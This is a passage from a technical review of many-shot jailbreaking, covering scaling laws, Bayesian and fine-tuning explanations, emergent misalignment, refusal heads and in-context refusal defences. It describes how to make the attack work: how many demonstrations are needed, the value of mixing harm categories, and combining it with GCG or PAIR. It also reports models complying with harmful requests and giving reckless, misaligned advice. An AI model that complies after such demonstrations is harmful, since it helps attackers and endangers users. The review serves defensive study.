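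An invented example shows how differently the three constants affect an attacker. Suppose a model starts to comply when the NLL falls to 1, a probability of about 37% for the prepared answer. If *K* is zero, the attacker needs *C*^(1/*α*) demonstrations. The table also converts this number into tokens, at 300 per demonstration, roughly the average in Anil and colleagues' longest prompts.

| *C* | *α* | *K* | Demonstrations needed | Tokens |
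|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 400 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 10,000 | 3 million |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 400 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | no number is enough | – |

If *C* doubles, the attack needs four times as many demonstrations, which can fit in a larger context window. Halving *α* squares the number needed, from 100 to 10,000. Raising *K* to the threshold stops the attack at every length. Researchers who try to train the effect away therefore check which constant their training changes, not only whether the attack fails at one length.

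The example also shows why forecasts far beyond the tested prompt lengths call for caution, since they depend heavily on constants that short prompts cannot determine precisely. If the true *α* were 0.45 instead of 0.5, the attack in the first row would need about 167 demonstrations, so a 10% error in the exponent becomes a 67% error in the prediction. A small floor, *K*, is also hard to detect from short prompts. With *C* at 10 and *α* at 0.5, a *K* of 0.5 raises the NLL after four demonstrations only from 5 to 5.5, but it quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to reach 1.

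Real measurements also have no fixed threshold like the 1 in this example. Anil and colleagues added up the negative log-likelihood of every token in an answer, so the total for an answer of several sentences was in the hundreds. It was still in the hundreds after 64 demonstrations, when Claude 2.0 was complying with about a third of the requests in three of the four categories. The model remained extremely unlikely to produce the exact prepared answer, but it could comply in many other words. For the yes-or-no personality questions, which had only one short answer to predict, the total fell close to zero as the harmful answer became nearly certain.

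The simple formula does not work for a prompt with no demonstrations, because *n*^(−*α*) grows without limit as *n* approaches zero. Anil and colleagues tried a variant that stays finite:

NLL(*n*) = *C* × (1 + *n*/*n*_c)^(−*α*) + *K*

The new constant, *n*_c, marks roughly where the curve starts to fall. The curve is almost flat when *n* is far below *n*_c and behaves like the ordinary power law when *n* is far above it. On the psychopathy questions, this version fitted an older family of models well even at small *n*. Anil and colleagues point out that the extra constant might explain the good fit, since a formula with more adjustable constants can fit more curves.

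The exponent was fairly stable across conditions. The four categories of harmful request had similar slopes even though their subjects were very different. Changing the layout of the invented dialogue moved the intercept but hardly affected the slope, so a monitor that recognises only one standard layout gives limited protection.

Ackerman and Panickssery found the same kind of power law in a newer open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using demonstrations from three data sources. Prompts with four demonstrations generally failed to produce inappropriate replies, but the model was highly susceptible at 48, the most that reliably fitted in the context window they used. Panickssery worked on both studies, so the two teams were not fully separate.

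Harmless tasks follow power laws too. Anil and colleagues measured the NLL of the correct answer on six question-answering datasets that test logic, common sense and general knowledge. The NLL fell as they added worked examples, and the curves again became roughly straight on a log-log plot. The resemblance suggests that harmful demonstrations work through the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples.

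But the evidence for a shared mechanism is indirect, because different processes can produce curves of the same shape. Anil and colleagues call the match only "some evidence". They measured the harmless tasks on the base model from which Anthropic trained Claude 2.0, while most of the harmful curves came from models with safety training. The match at least shows that power-law improvement is common with in-context learning and doesn't require harmful content.

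### How varied the demonstrations have to be

In Anil and colleagues' standard test, the demonstrations and the final request came from the same category. An attacker who wants dangerous information may have no examples of it to put in the prompt, so the researchers tested whether demonstrations on other subjects would work.

In one test, the final request was always about deception. The attack failed when all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category, but it worked about as well as the standard version when they came from every category except deception. The same pattern held for most of the categories tested, although leaving out the target category made the attack less effective in most cases. Even then, success kept rising with the number of demonstrations. A defence that checks whether the demonstrations match the subject of the final request would therefore miss many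 attacks.

The failure of the narrow prompts also shows that the content of the demonstrations mattered, at least for Claude 2.0 at the lengths in this test. A prompt full of discrimination examples is long, but it did not work on deception requests. Length alone might still account for part of the many-shot effect, since Kim and colleagues found that long prompts of harmless filler can weaken refusals too.

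A more recent experiment supports the role of variety. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that accept both images and text. They kept the number of harmful demonstrations at eight and varied how many categories of harm the demonstrations covered. In the text version, going from one category to eight raised the success rate from 26% to 42% on GPT-5.4 and from 28% to 44% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rate also rose on the other five models.

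However, Zhang and colleagues also altered both the demonstrations and the final request to mislead the model, so the percentages overstate the effect of the demonstrations alone. The comparison between one category and eight is more informative because both used the same kind of alterations.

Narrow examples may still sometimes have broad effects. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which bad answers on a narrow subject lead a model to give bad answers to unrelated questions. They presented the same harmful answers in different ways, such as demonstrations to continue or evidence to read. On a susceptible Gemini model, presenting them as demonstrations raised the rate of broadly misaligned answers by 30 to 32 percentage points. Controls that matched the format and length showed that harmful content was necessary but not sufficient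 for this effect.

This does not directly contradict the failure of Anil and colleagues' discrimination prompts, because Liu and colleagues counted misaligned answers to unrelated questions, not compliance with harmful requests. The effect they found also depended strongly on the model. These results suggest that the earlier finding on narrow prompts may not hold for every model, and that a model can read harmful text without imitating it as long as the prompt does not present that text as a pattern to continue.

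### A separate test on HarmBench

Another part of Anil and colleagues' team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code, using HarmBench's 200 standard requests. GPT-4 judged the results using HarmBench's instructions, and it agreed with the benchmark's existing labels on 91% of a large sample of replies. A reply counted as a success only if it contained the requested behaviour or a clear attempt at it, which is a stricter test than the absence of a refusal.

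With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. In the benchmark's published results, the best earlier black-box attack on Claude 2.0 was PAIR, which succeeded on 2%. Persuasive rewriting, human-written jailbreaks and plain requests all scored zero. As in Wei and colleagues' comparison, the rates for the other attacks came from someone else's runs, but here the gap is 29 percentage points, and differences in judging and set-up are unlikely to explain all of it.

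Topic variety mattered less in this test. Choosing demonstrations from the same category as the final request raised the success rate, especially in short prompts, but the attack also worked with demonstrations from mixed categories. HarmBench has too few distinct requests in each category to fill a long prompt, so the same-category prompts repeated some requests. The categories with the fewest requests also supplied the fewest demonstrations to the mixed prompts and had the lowest success rates. Anil and colleagues therefore warn against treating a low success rate in one category as evidence that the model is robust there.

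The replication also confirmed that combining demonstrations with other jailbreaks can make the attack more effective.

### Results on newer models

Claude 2.0 and the first versions of GPT-4 date from 2023, and results on later models vary widely. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured many-shot jailbreaking on four newer models before testing a defence. They gave each model 32 to 256 demonstrations and judged the replies with a classifier. On Llama 3.1 8B the success rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations. On Qwen2.5 7B it rose from 22.0% to 39.5% between 32 and 256 demonstrations. It was much lower on the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, reaching only 10.7% and 12.1% with 256 demonstrations.

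The exact figures for the open models are somewhat uncertain. With 32 demonstrations, Chen and colleagues report 39.5% for Qwen in their main results but 22.0% in their test of longer prompts, which gives 39.5% for 256. The main results also give 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B with 32 demonstrations, but in the test of longer prompts it peaks at that rate with 64. The gap between the small open models and the two larger ones is still wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference in resistance.

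Gemini 2.5 Flash was less vulnerable after 256 demonstrations than Claude 2.0 was after 64 in any of the four categories. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the comparison suggests that hundreds of plain demonstrations no longer work as well on some large commercial models. The reason may be that developers trained the models against such prompts, or that a filter in front of a model caught some of them.

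Zhang and colleagues' results are less reassuring. With text prompts, going from no demonstrations to 12 raised the success rate from 11% to 47% on GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. These rates again include the effect of the altered text, although the altered request succeeded far less often without demonstrations. The test also covered some fairly mild categories, such as legal advice and political lobbying.

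Zhang and colleagues also varied the mix of harmful and benign demonstrations while keeping the total at eight. The success rate on GPT-5.4 was 12% when two of the eight were harmful, barely above the rate with no demonstrations, and 36% when all eight were harmful. Because the benign demonstrations replaced harmful ones, part of the difference comes from having fewer harmful demonstrations.

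## Why demonstrations change what a model will answer

There are two main explanations of why harmful demonstrations work. In the Bayesian explanation, a model's replies come from a mixture of a harmful and a safe source of text, and demonstrations shift the mixture towards one or the other. In the other, demonstrations act like a brief round of fine-tuning whose effect ends with the conversation. Both have some experimental support, but the simplest version of each makes predictions that don't match the evidence.

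### A mixture of harmful and safe text

Wei and colleagues supported their attack and defence with a Bayesian theory. They write the probability that a model gives to any text as

P = λ × P_H + (1 − λ) × P_S

P_H is the probability under an imaginary model that always complies with harmful requests, P_S is the probability under one that always behaves safely, and λ is the harmful model's share of the mixture. Safety training makes λ small. Wei and colleagues doubt it can reach exactly zero, because language is complex and the training data contains toxic text.

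The theory rests on three assumptions:

- Both sources give every request the same probability, so only the replies distinguish them.
- Within each source, earlier dialogue has no effect on the reply to the current request. Demonstrations can therefore change the mixture but not how either source behaves.
- The sources' typical replies are easy to tell apart. The harmful source's most likely reply is more than e^Δ times as probable under that source as under the safe one, and the same holds in reverse for the safe source's most likely reply.

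Bayes' rule then gives the harmful source's share after any set of demonstrations. Its odds start at λ/(1 − λ), and each demonstration multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities that the two sources give to it. The first two assumptions reduce this to the ratio for the reply alone. Suppose it is exactly e^Δ for every compliant reply and e^(−Δ) for every refusal. After *h* harmful and *s* safe demonstrations,

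ln(odds) = ln(λ / (1 − λ)) + Δ × (*h* − *s*)

Wei and colleagues' theorem concerns the expected harmfulness of the reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. To bring it within ε of what the harmful source alone would produce, it is enough to use *k* harmful demonstrations, where

*k* ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

For safe demonstrations, which bring the harmfulness within ε of the safe source's, 1 − λ replaces λ.

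With λ = 0.0001, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the three logarithms add up to 0.69 + 9.21 + 2.30 = 12.2. Half of that is 6.1, so seven harmful demonstrations are enough. For safe demonstrations the middle term is almost zero, so the total is 3.0, half of that is 1.5, and two demonstrations are enough. Because λ appears inside a logarithm, making the harmful source 100 times rarer raises the number of harmful demonstrations only from seven to nine.

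Wei and colleagues see the gap between the two numbers as matching their experiments, in which the defence used only one or two demonstrations and the attack used more. The theorem gives this comparison little support. With λ at 0.0001 and no attack in the prompt, the expected harmfulness is already within 0.0001 of the safe source's, so the model meets the target without any safe demonstrations. A defence matters when the prompt also contains an attack, which the theorem doesn't cover. The formula for the odds does cover it, and with the same λ and Δ it gives these results:

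| Harmful demonstrations | Safe demonstrations | Harmful source's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 69% |
| 7 | 0 | 99.2% |
| 7 | 2 | 69% |
| 7 | 4 | 3.9% |

After seven harmful demonstrations, two refusals still leave the harmful source with by far the larger share, and it takes four to bring that share below 10%. By the same arithmetic, a defender facing 200 harmful demonstrations would need 197 refusals to get below 10%.

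The formula also contains only the numbers of demonstrations, so it predicts that their order makes no difference. But Chen and colleagues found that the effect of safe demonstrations depends heavily on their position in the prompt. The simple mixture therefore leaves out something important about how models use context, even if demonstrations do act as evidence about what kind of text comes next.

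### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned a similar idea into a curve that they could fit to measurements. Their law gives the probability of the next example's answer after *n* examples of the same kind:

p(*n*) = [ρ₊ × P₊^(*Kn*+1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(*Kn*+1)] / [ρ₊ × P₊^(*Kn*) + ρ₋ × P₋^(*Kn*)]

The prior ρ₊ is the initial share of the source that matches the examples, and ρ₋ is the initial share of the alternative source. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that these sources give to an example's answer. *K* measures how efficiently the model learns from examples, since a long, informative example should count for more than a short one. Each example adds *K* × ln(P₊/P₋) to the log-odds of the matching source, which corresponds to Δ in Wei and colleagues' theory.

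These parameters separate two things that safety training might change. It could lower ρ₊ and make harmful behaviour a less likely starting point, or it could change P₊ or *K* and make the behaviour harder to bring back with examples. Consider an invented model with ρ₊ = 0.001, P₊ = 0.8, P₋ = 0.1 and *K* = 0.1:

| Change to the model | Examples until the two sources have equal shares |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
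| Prior ρ₊ 100 times smaller | 55 |
| Efficiency *K* halved | 66 |
| P₊ reduced to 0.1, the same as P₋ | no number is enough |

Cutting the prior a hundredfold means an attacker needs only 22 more examples, which is little protection when the context window holds hundreds. A defender would gain much more from changing what the model can learn from examples.

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models that they trained from scratch on synthetic text. Five random processes each generated a fifth of the text, so the true priors were known to be equal. The priors estimated by fitting the law were noisy but roughly equal. This is a useful check because a curve can fit well even if its parameters don't correspond to anything real.

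They then fine-tuned the models on text from one of the five processes. A little fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but left most of what the models had learned about the other processes intact. More fine-tuning damaged that too. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior changed, so the same amount of safety training might suppress unwanted behaviour less in a larger model.

Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred text over rejected text, had broader effects, changing the probabilities within all five processes and even lowering those for the preferred one. With enough of this training, every curve that Arora and colleagues tried fitted less well. Training therefore changes more than the prior, at least in these small models.

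Arora and colleagues next tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They filled the context windows with examples from reasoning tests, personality questions and HarmBench, and recorded the probability of the expected answer after each example. They compared the Bayesian law with the power law used in many-shot jailbreaking research, a bounded version of that power law, and an S-shaped logistic curve. The table gives each curve's typical error as a percentage of the average probability.

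| Curve | Synthetic text: fitted to the first 5% of points, tested on the rest | Seven real models: fitted to all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 4.9 | 16.3 |
| Power law | 6.2 | 16.8 |
| Bounded power law | 11.4 | 16.4 |
| Logistic curve | 8.1 | 16.0 |

The Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, but only on synthetic text. On the real models, the four curves were nearly tied, though the logistic curve's small lead over the Bayesian law was statistically significant. Error varied much more between models than between curves. The Bayesian law's error was 6.9% on Llama 3.1 8B and 29% on Gemma 2B, where the other curves did about as badly.

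Arora and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Base is only pretrained, while Instruct was trained further to follow instructions and behave safely. In the fitted law, Instruct had a lower prior on harmful requests and on the three undesirable personalities. But with enough examples, the harmful source's share approached 100% in both versions. The extra training lowered the prior on harmful behaviour but left the model able to learn it from examples.

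This fits the success of many-shot jailbreaking, but the evidence comes from one pair of models, and the conclusion depends on reading the law's parameters literally. The rival curves fit about as well and have no parameter for a prior. Arora and colleagues conclude only that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how the models behave, and say that they "do not claim to have proven that LLMs are Bayesian learners". They also measured probabilities, which can rise while a model keeps refusing.

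### Whether every demonstration counts equally

In both formulas, each new demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds. Anil and colleagues' results for Claude 2.0 look different. On requests about deception, the log-odds of success rose by about 0.23 per demonstration between 4 and 16 demonstrations, but by less than 0.01 per demonstration between 64 and 128.

Some of that slowdown could come from averaging over requests, because the easy ones succeed after fewer demonstrations, leaving the hard ones. But a difference of more than twentyfold still suggests that later demonstrations have less effect than earlier ones.

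Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built this into a Bayesian model. They let the evidence from *N* demonstrations grow more slowly than *N*:

ln(odds) = *b* + γ × *N*^(1−α) + *a* × *m*

The constant *b* is the prior log-odds of a behaviour, γ sets the strength of the evidence that demonstrations supply, and α sets how quickly later demonstrations lose force. The last term describes activation steering, which in this account shifts the prior. Researchers calculate the average difference between the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt) for two contrasting sets of prompts, multiply it by a strength *m*, and add the result to the activations as the model runs.

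Setting the log-odds to zero gives the tipping point, the number of demonstrations at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

*N*\* = (−(*a* × *m* + *b*) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

With no steering, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a behaviour that starts at 1% reaches its tipping point after 21 demonstrations, and one that starts at 0.01% reaches it after 85. If every demonstration counted equally, α would be 0 and the tipping points would come after about 5 and 9 demonstrations. So lowering the prior is a better defence in this model than in Wei and colleagues' theory, although a long context window can still hold 85 demonstrations.

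Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with up to 128 demonstrations. Each demonstration was a yes-or-no question answered as a psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic person would answer it, or as someone who believes that life has no meaning or that morality does not exist. The formula predicted the probability of such answers at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. Its predicted tipping points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. Steering towards a personality reduced the number of demonstrations needed to produce it, and steering away increased the number.

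These correlations are impressive, but the task was unusually simple, since every reply was a yes or a no. The formula also had four adjustable constants and described averages over many questions. Steering usually worked in only one or a few of the model's layers, and it had no clear effect on some other models. The results support the idea of accumulating evidence better than they support the full theory. They also don't show how much of the theory would hold for long harmful answers or much larger models.

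### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

When developers fine-tune a model by gradient descent, they adjust its weights to make the desired answers more likely. A prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights. Some researchers argue that this has much the same effect as fine-tuning the model on the examples in the prompt.

Demonstrations can have the same effect on a computation inside a language model as a change to its weights. The model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes the result. In a simplified example with single numbers, suppose that a weight in the feedforward network is 2, and that demonstrations change the attention layer's output from 3 to 4. The product rises from 6 to 8. Without the demonstrations, changing the weight to 2⅔ would also give 8, so the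 result alone doesn't show whether the input or the weight changed.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved the general version. Let *A*(*x*) be the attention output for a token *x* alone, *A*(*C*, *x*) the output with a context *C* in front of it, and *W* the first matrix of weights in the feedforward network. In a simplified block, removing the context and adding this matrix to *W* leaves the result unchanged:

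Δ*W* = *W* × (*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)) × *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

Multiplying Δ*W* by *A*(*x*) gives *W* × (*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)), which is exactly what the context contributed. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to full stacks of blocks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers more realistic blocks and every position in the text.

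The result holds for any context, including random words, and for an untrained model, so it is not evidence that the model learns anything useful from demonstrations. The equivalent weight change also differs from token to token, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to everything the model does afterwards.

Adding the context one token at a time gives a series of weight changes that resembles gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues point out that this resemblance follows from simple algebra, because any series of additions can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen objective. A closer match to ordinary learning needs further conditions. For example, with a simplified form of attention and specially chosen weights, the context has the same effect as one step of gradient descent on the examples.

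They also compared the two processes in a small transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships. The implicit changes and real fine-tuning reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. This is better evidence of learning than the identity alone. But this study and Innocenti and Achour's used only such toy problems, so neither shows that a large language model responds to harmful dialogues as if it had been fine-tuned on them.

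Tests on an ordinary language model found clear differences between in-context learning and fine-tuning. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) gave LLaMA-7B up to eight demonstrations of a text-classification task, separately fine-tuned it on the same examples, and compared the ten most probable next tokens. Reordering the demonstrations in the prompt changed these tokens less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did.

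Gradient descent and in-context learning also respond differently to the order of examples. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples before it changes the weights, so their order cannot matter. In-context learning depends on order, and in Shen and colleagues' tests it was more sensitive to order than even the versions of gradient descent that order can affect. The simple fine-tuning account and Wei and colleagues' mixture therefore both wrongly predict that the order of demonstrations makes no difference.

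Demonstrations also usually gave better accuracy than fine-tuning. On a news-classification task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the task from the demonstrations and draw on what it already knows, which is closer to the Bayesian explanation. They describe the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis.

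### How harmful demonstrations move a model's activations

Chen and colleagues applied the fine-tuning account to many-shot jailbreaking. They first measured how demonstrations change a model's activations for a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Using harmful and harmless requests without demonstrations, they mapped the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in two dimensions, and the two kinds of request fell in different regions. They then placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before the harmful request and plotted its position on the map.

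With one demonstration, the model's internal representations of the request stayed in the harmful region. They moved progressively closer to the harmless region with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations. With 16, they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side and resembled those of a request the model would answer.

Chen and colleagues call the movement nearly linear and suggest that each demonstration adds a small, consistent push. But they doubled the number of demonstrations at each step, so if the clusters are evenly spaced, each added demonstration moves the request less than the one before. That would match the diminishing effect in other experiments.

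The drift in activations does not show which explanation is right. Either fine-tuning on harmful answers or a growing share for the harmful source might cause it. Bigelow and colleagues also describe demonstrations as moving a model's activations in a particular direction, and interpret the movement as accumulating evidence. According to *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), other researchers think that a model compresses the demonstrations into a single vector that steers it towards the task, which could also produce a drift. A map of activations with equally long, harmless demonstrations before the same request would at least show how much of the movement depends on harmful content.

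To explain the drift, Chen and colleagues suppose that *N* harmful demonstrations have the same effect as a small gradient step on the demonstrations' answers. They then use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line near its starting point. The change in the activation *Z* of a request *x* is approximately

Δ*Z*(*x*) ≈ −(η / *N*) × Σ ∇*Z*(*x*) ∇*L*ᵢ

Here η is the size of the step, *L*ᵢ is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer in demonstration *i*, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and the sum runs over all *N* demonstrations. This first-order formula omits terms that grow with the square of the step, so it is accurate only when the step is small. A drift that takes a request from one region of the map to another may be too large for the approximation to hold.

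The factor 1/*N* is also a problem because it turns the sum into an average, and the average of 16 similar gradients is about as large as the average of two. Unless η grows with the number of demonstrations, the formula does not predict the observation it is meant to explain, that more demonstrations cause more drift. If η does grow, the first-order approximation becomes less accurate.

Before the expansion, Chen and colleagues treat the effect of the prompt as a gradient step on the harmful answers, and this is the most important part of their argument. Dherin and colleagues' identity guarantees that an equivalent weight change exists, but not that harmful fine-tuning would make the same change. Chen and colleagues write that the expansion "proves" the match in direction, but they list the approximation among their limitations and say that it does not capture every detail of a model's architecture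 or safety training.

The fine-tuning account is therefore best read as an analogy that has led to useful experiments. The Bayesian account has more direct support because its formulas have predicted measurements not used to fit them, although mostly in small models and simple tasks.

### When narrow examples cause broad misbehaviour

Both explanations have to account for emergent misalignment, the spread of bad answers from one narrow subject to unrelated ones. Researchers first found it in fine-tuned models. Liu and colleagues produced it with a prompt alone by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asking it questions on other subjects. In one case, a person felt isolated after moving abroad, and the model advised them to cut off all social support.

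The effect hardly depended on how closely the questions resembled the examples. After Liu and colleagues removed every question that touched on money, physical danger, medicine, crime or vulnerable people, 28.6% of the answers given after the financial examples were still misaligned. The rate was 1.1% when the prompt presented the same advice as documents to consult.

In further tests, examples in question-and-answer form had no effect if a label described them as mistakes to avoid. For documents, an explicit instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68%, but it had no effect when the text contained safe advice of matching length.

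A Bayesian account can accommodate this fairly easily, because an earlier reply by the assistant is evidence about how the assistant behaves, while a quoted document is mainly evidence about what someone else wrote. The fine-tuning account needs an extra step, because a document also changes the activations and so has an equivalent weight change. The account would have to explain why that change does not make the model imitate the document.

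Neither explanation predicts the results with longer prompts. For the financial examples, the gap between demonstrations and documents was largest with two to eight examples and shrank beyond that because Gemini refused more often, the opposite of the usual many-shot pattern. More reckless advice may make the danger easier for the model to detect, but Liu and colleagues did not establish the cause.

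The effect appeared clearly in Gemini and Grok 4.1 but not in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Several smaller open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, mostly because they refused or became incoherent. Any general theory of in-context learning has to allow for large differences in how models are trained.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that demonstrations work in the same way as fine-tuning. Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data and tested them on 822 varied prompts. Answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompts were from the training data, as measured by the original model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They found no such trend when they instead used prompts to give a model an evil persona.

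If demonstrations were temporary fine-tuning, their effects should fade with distance too. Liu and colleagues' results on unrelated questions suggest that they may not, but the comparison with Li and colleagues' work is loose. The two groups used different models, and Li and colleagues used persona prompts rather than sets of demonstrations. A question on another subject is also not necessarily distant in a model's activations. A much better test would measure the same distances after demonstrations and after fine-tuning on identical examples.

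Other work on fine-tuning supports something closer to a mixture. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring patterns in the activations of four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened patterns related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened others related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. When the researchers strengthened a single pattern by hand, up to 62% of an aligned model's answers became misaligned. Adjusting the patterns in misaligned models brought their rates of misaligned answers almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for likely origins of these patterns and found many stories about villains and domination.

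On this view, pretraining gives a model a set of characters, and later training or a prompt can bring out one of them. Li and colleagues dispute that there is a general switch to an evil persona. In one model, the direction in the activations associated with misalignment was similar after training on bad medical and bad financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction even made the model trained on bad medical advice worse. There may be several harmful sources instead of the single one in Wei and colleagues' theory. That might also help explain why narrow sets of demonstrations failed on requests about other subjects in some of Anil and colleagues' tests.

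### The parts of a model that affect refusal

Some researchers have begun to trace refusals to particular attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each carry information from one part of the text to another. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a direction in the activations that is common to refusals where the model lacks the knowledge to answer and refusals where the request is unsafe. In all three models tested, disabling the five heads most closely tied to this direction weakened it more than disabling random heads did. Copying the heads' activity into prompts that would not normally cause a refusal strengthened the direction.

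The heads were mostly in the late layers of the Llama and Qwen models but spread across the middle and late layers of Gemma. The study does not claim to have found the complete circuit. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in models that reason before answering, a small fraction of heads had the opposite effect, making the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Harmful demonstrations might work by weakening heads that promote refusal or by strengthening heads that suppress it. This is a guess, because neither study traced the effect of demonstrations. Researchers could test it by adding harmful demonstrations one at a time and recording how these heads respond, then holding the heads at their normal activity to see whether the model goes back to refusing.

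## Safe demonstrations and written warnings as a guard

A company that runs a model controls the whole prompt, so it can add demonstrations of refusal (the in-context defence), a written warning, or both to whatever a user sends, without changing the model's weights. In tests since 2023, refusals at the start of the prompt stopped many ready-made jailbreaks but did little against long runs of harmful demonstrations. Text added after the user's request worked much better against these long runs, although there is less evidence for this.

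### How the in-context defence works

Wei and colleagues describe three steps. The developer collects a few harmful requests, then gets a safe reply to each by putting it to an aligned model with no attack attached. The developer then places these pairs in front of every user's input. If *f* is the original model, the defended model *g* answers a request *x* as

*g*(*x*) = *f*([*x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*])

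where each *x*ᵢ is a harmful request and each *y*ᵢ is a refusal. The same pairs can serve for every user and every model. A business that builds a product on another company's model can also use the method, because it needs only the ability to add earlier turns to a conversation.

Wei and colleagues drew the requests at random from AdvBench, generated the refusals with Vicuna, and used only one or two request-refusal pairs. They compared the results with those of Self-Reminder, an earlier defence that puts a written instruction to be safe in the system message.

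### Ready-made attacks and attacks tuned to the defence

The first tests used two black-box attacks. One added GCG strings that the researchers had optimised on other models, and the other was PAIR. The success rates on AdvBench, in per cent, were:

| Attack and model | No defence | Self-Reminder | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG, Vicuna | 60 | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| Transferred GCG, Llama 2 | 21 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
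| Transferred GCG, Qwen | 35 | 32 | 22 | 21 |
| Transferred GCG, GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 59 | 50 | 51 | 48 |
| PAIR, Llama 2 | 26 | 25 | 16 | 2 |
| PAIR, Qwen | 43 | 34 | 14 | 12 |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

Wei and colleagues say that two example refusals bring the attack success rate to nearly 0% in most cases. This holds in five of the eight rows, including one that started at 1%. The clearest failure is PAIR on Vicuna, which still succeeded on 48% of requests. PAIR can reword its prompts after a refusal, while a transferred GCG string stays the same, but this is at most part of the explanation because the same two examples cut PAIR's success rate to 2% on Llama 2 and GPT-4. Vicuna was also easier to jailbreak without the examples, so they may have had less safety training to build on.

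Wei and colleagues then tested adaptive attacks. They ran GCG and AutoDAN, another white-box search, with the refusals already in the prompt, so that each search optimised its text to work despite them. With two refusals, GCG's average success rate on the three open models fell from 65% to 40%, and AutoDAN's fell from 67% to 44%. On Vicuna, GCG still succeeded 75% of the time, down from 95%.

The same defence worked much better against transferred GCG on Vicuna, where it cut the success rate from 60% to 4%. Part of the difference arises because access to Vicuna's weights made GCG stronger even with no defence. But the proportional reduction was also smaller with that access, at 21% compared with 93% for the transferred attack. Much of the protection against the ready-made strings therefore seems to have depended on their not having been optimised against the defended prompt. The searches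 ran for only 100 steps, and longer ones might have succeeded more often.

One weakness of these tests is that the refusals and the test requests both came from AdvBench. Near-duplicates matter less here than in the attack experiments, because a prompt with two examples can closely match only a few test requests. But a language model wrote all of AdvBench in much the same style, so the results are weak evidence about requests that look different. A later study, which shares three researchers with this one, used HarmBench requests and three newer open models. Fixed refusals cut the average success rate of transferred GCG attacks from 34.9% to 9.9%, but that of PAIR attacks only from 33.3% to 21.5%.

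### What the refusals cost

Two refusals add very little text. They increased Vicuna's average inference time by 2% and GPT-4's by less than 1%. They also had little effect on general usefulness:

| Model and benchmark | No defence | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GLUE | 70.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4, GLUE | 88.1 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.68 | 6.78 | 6.59 |
| GPT-4, MT-Bench | 8.89 | 9.17 | 9.24 |

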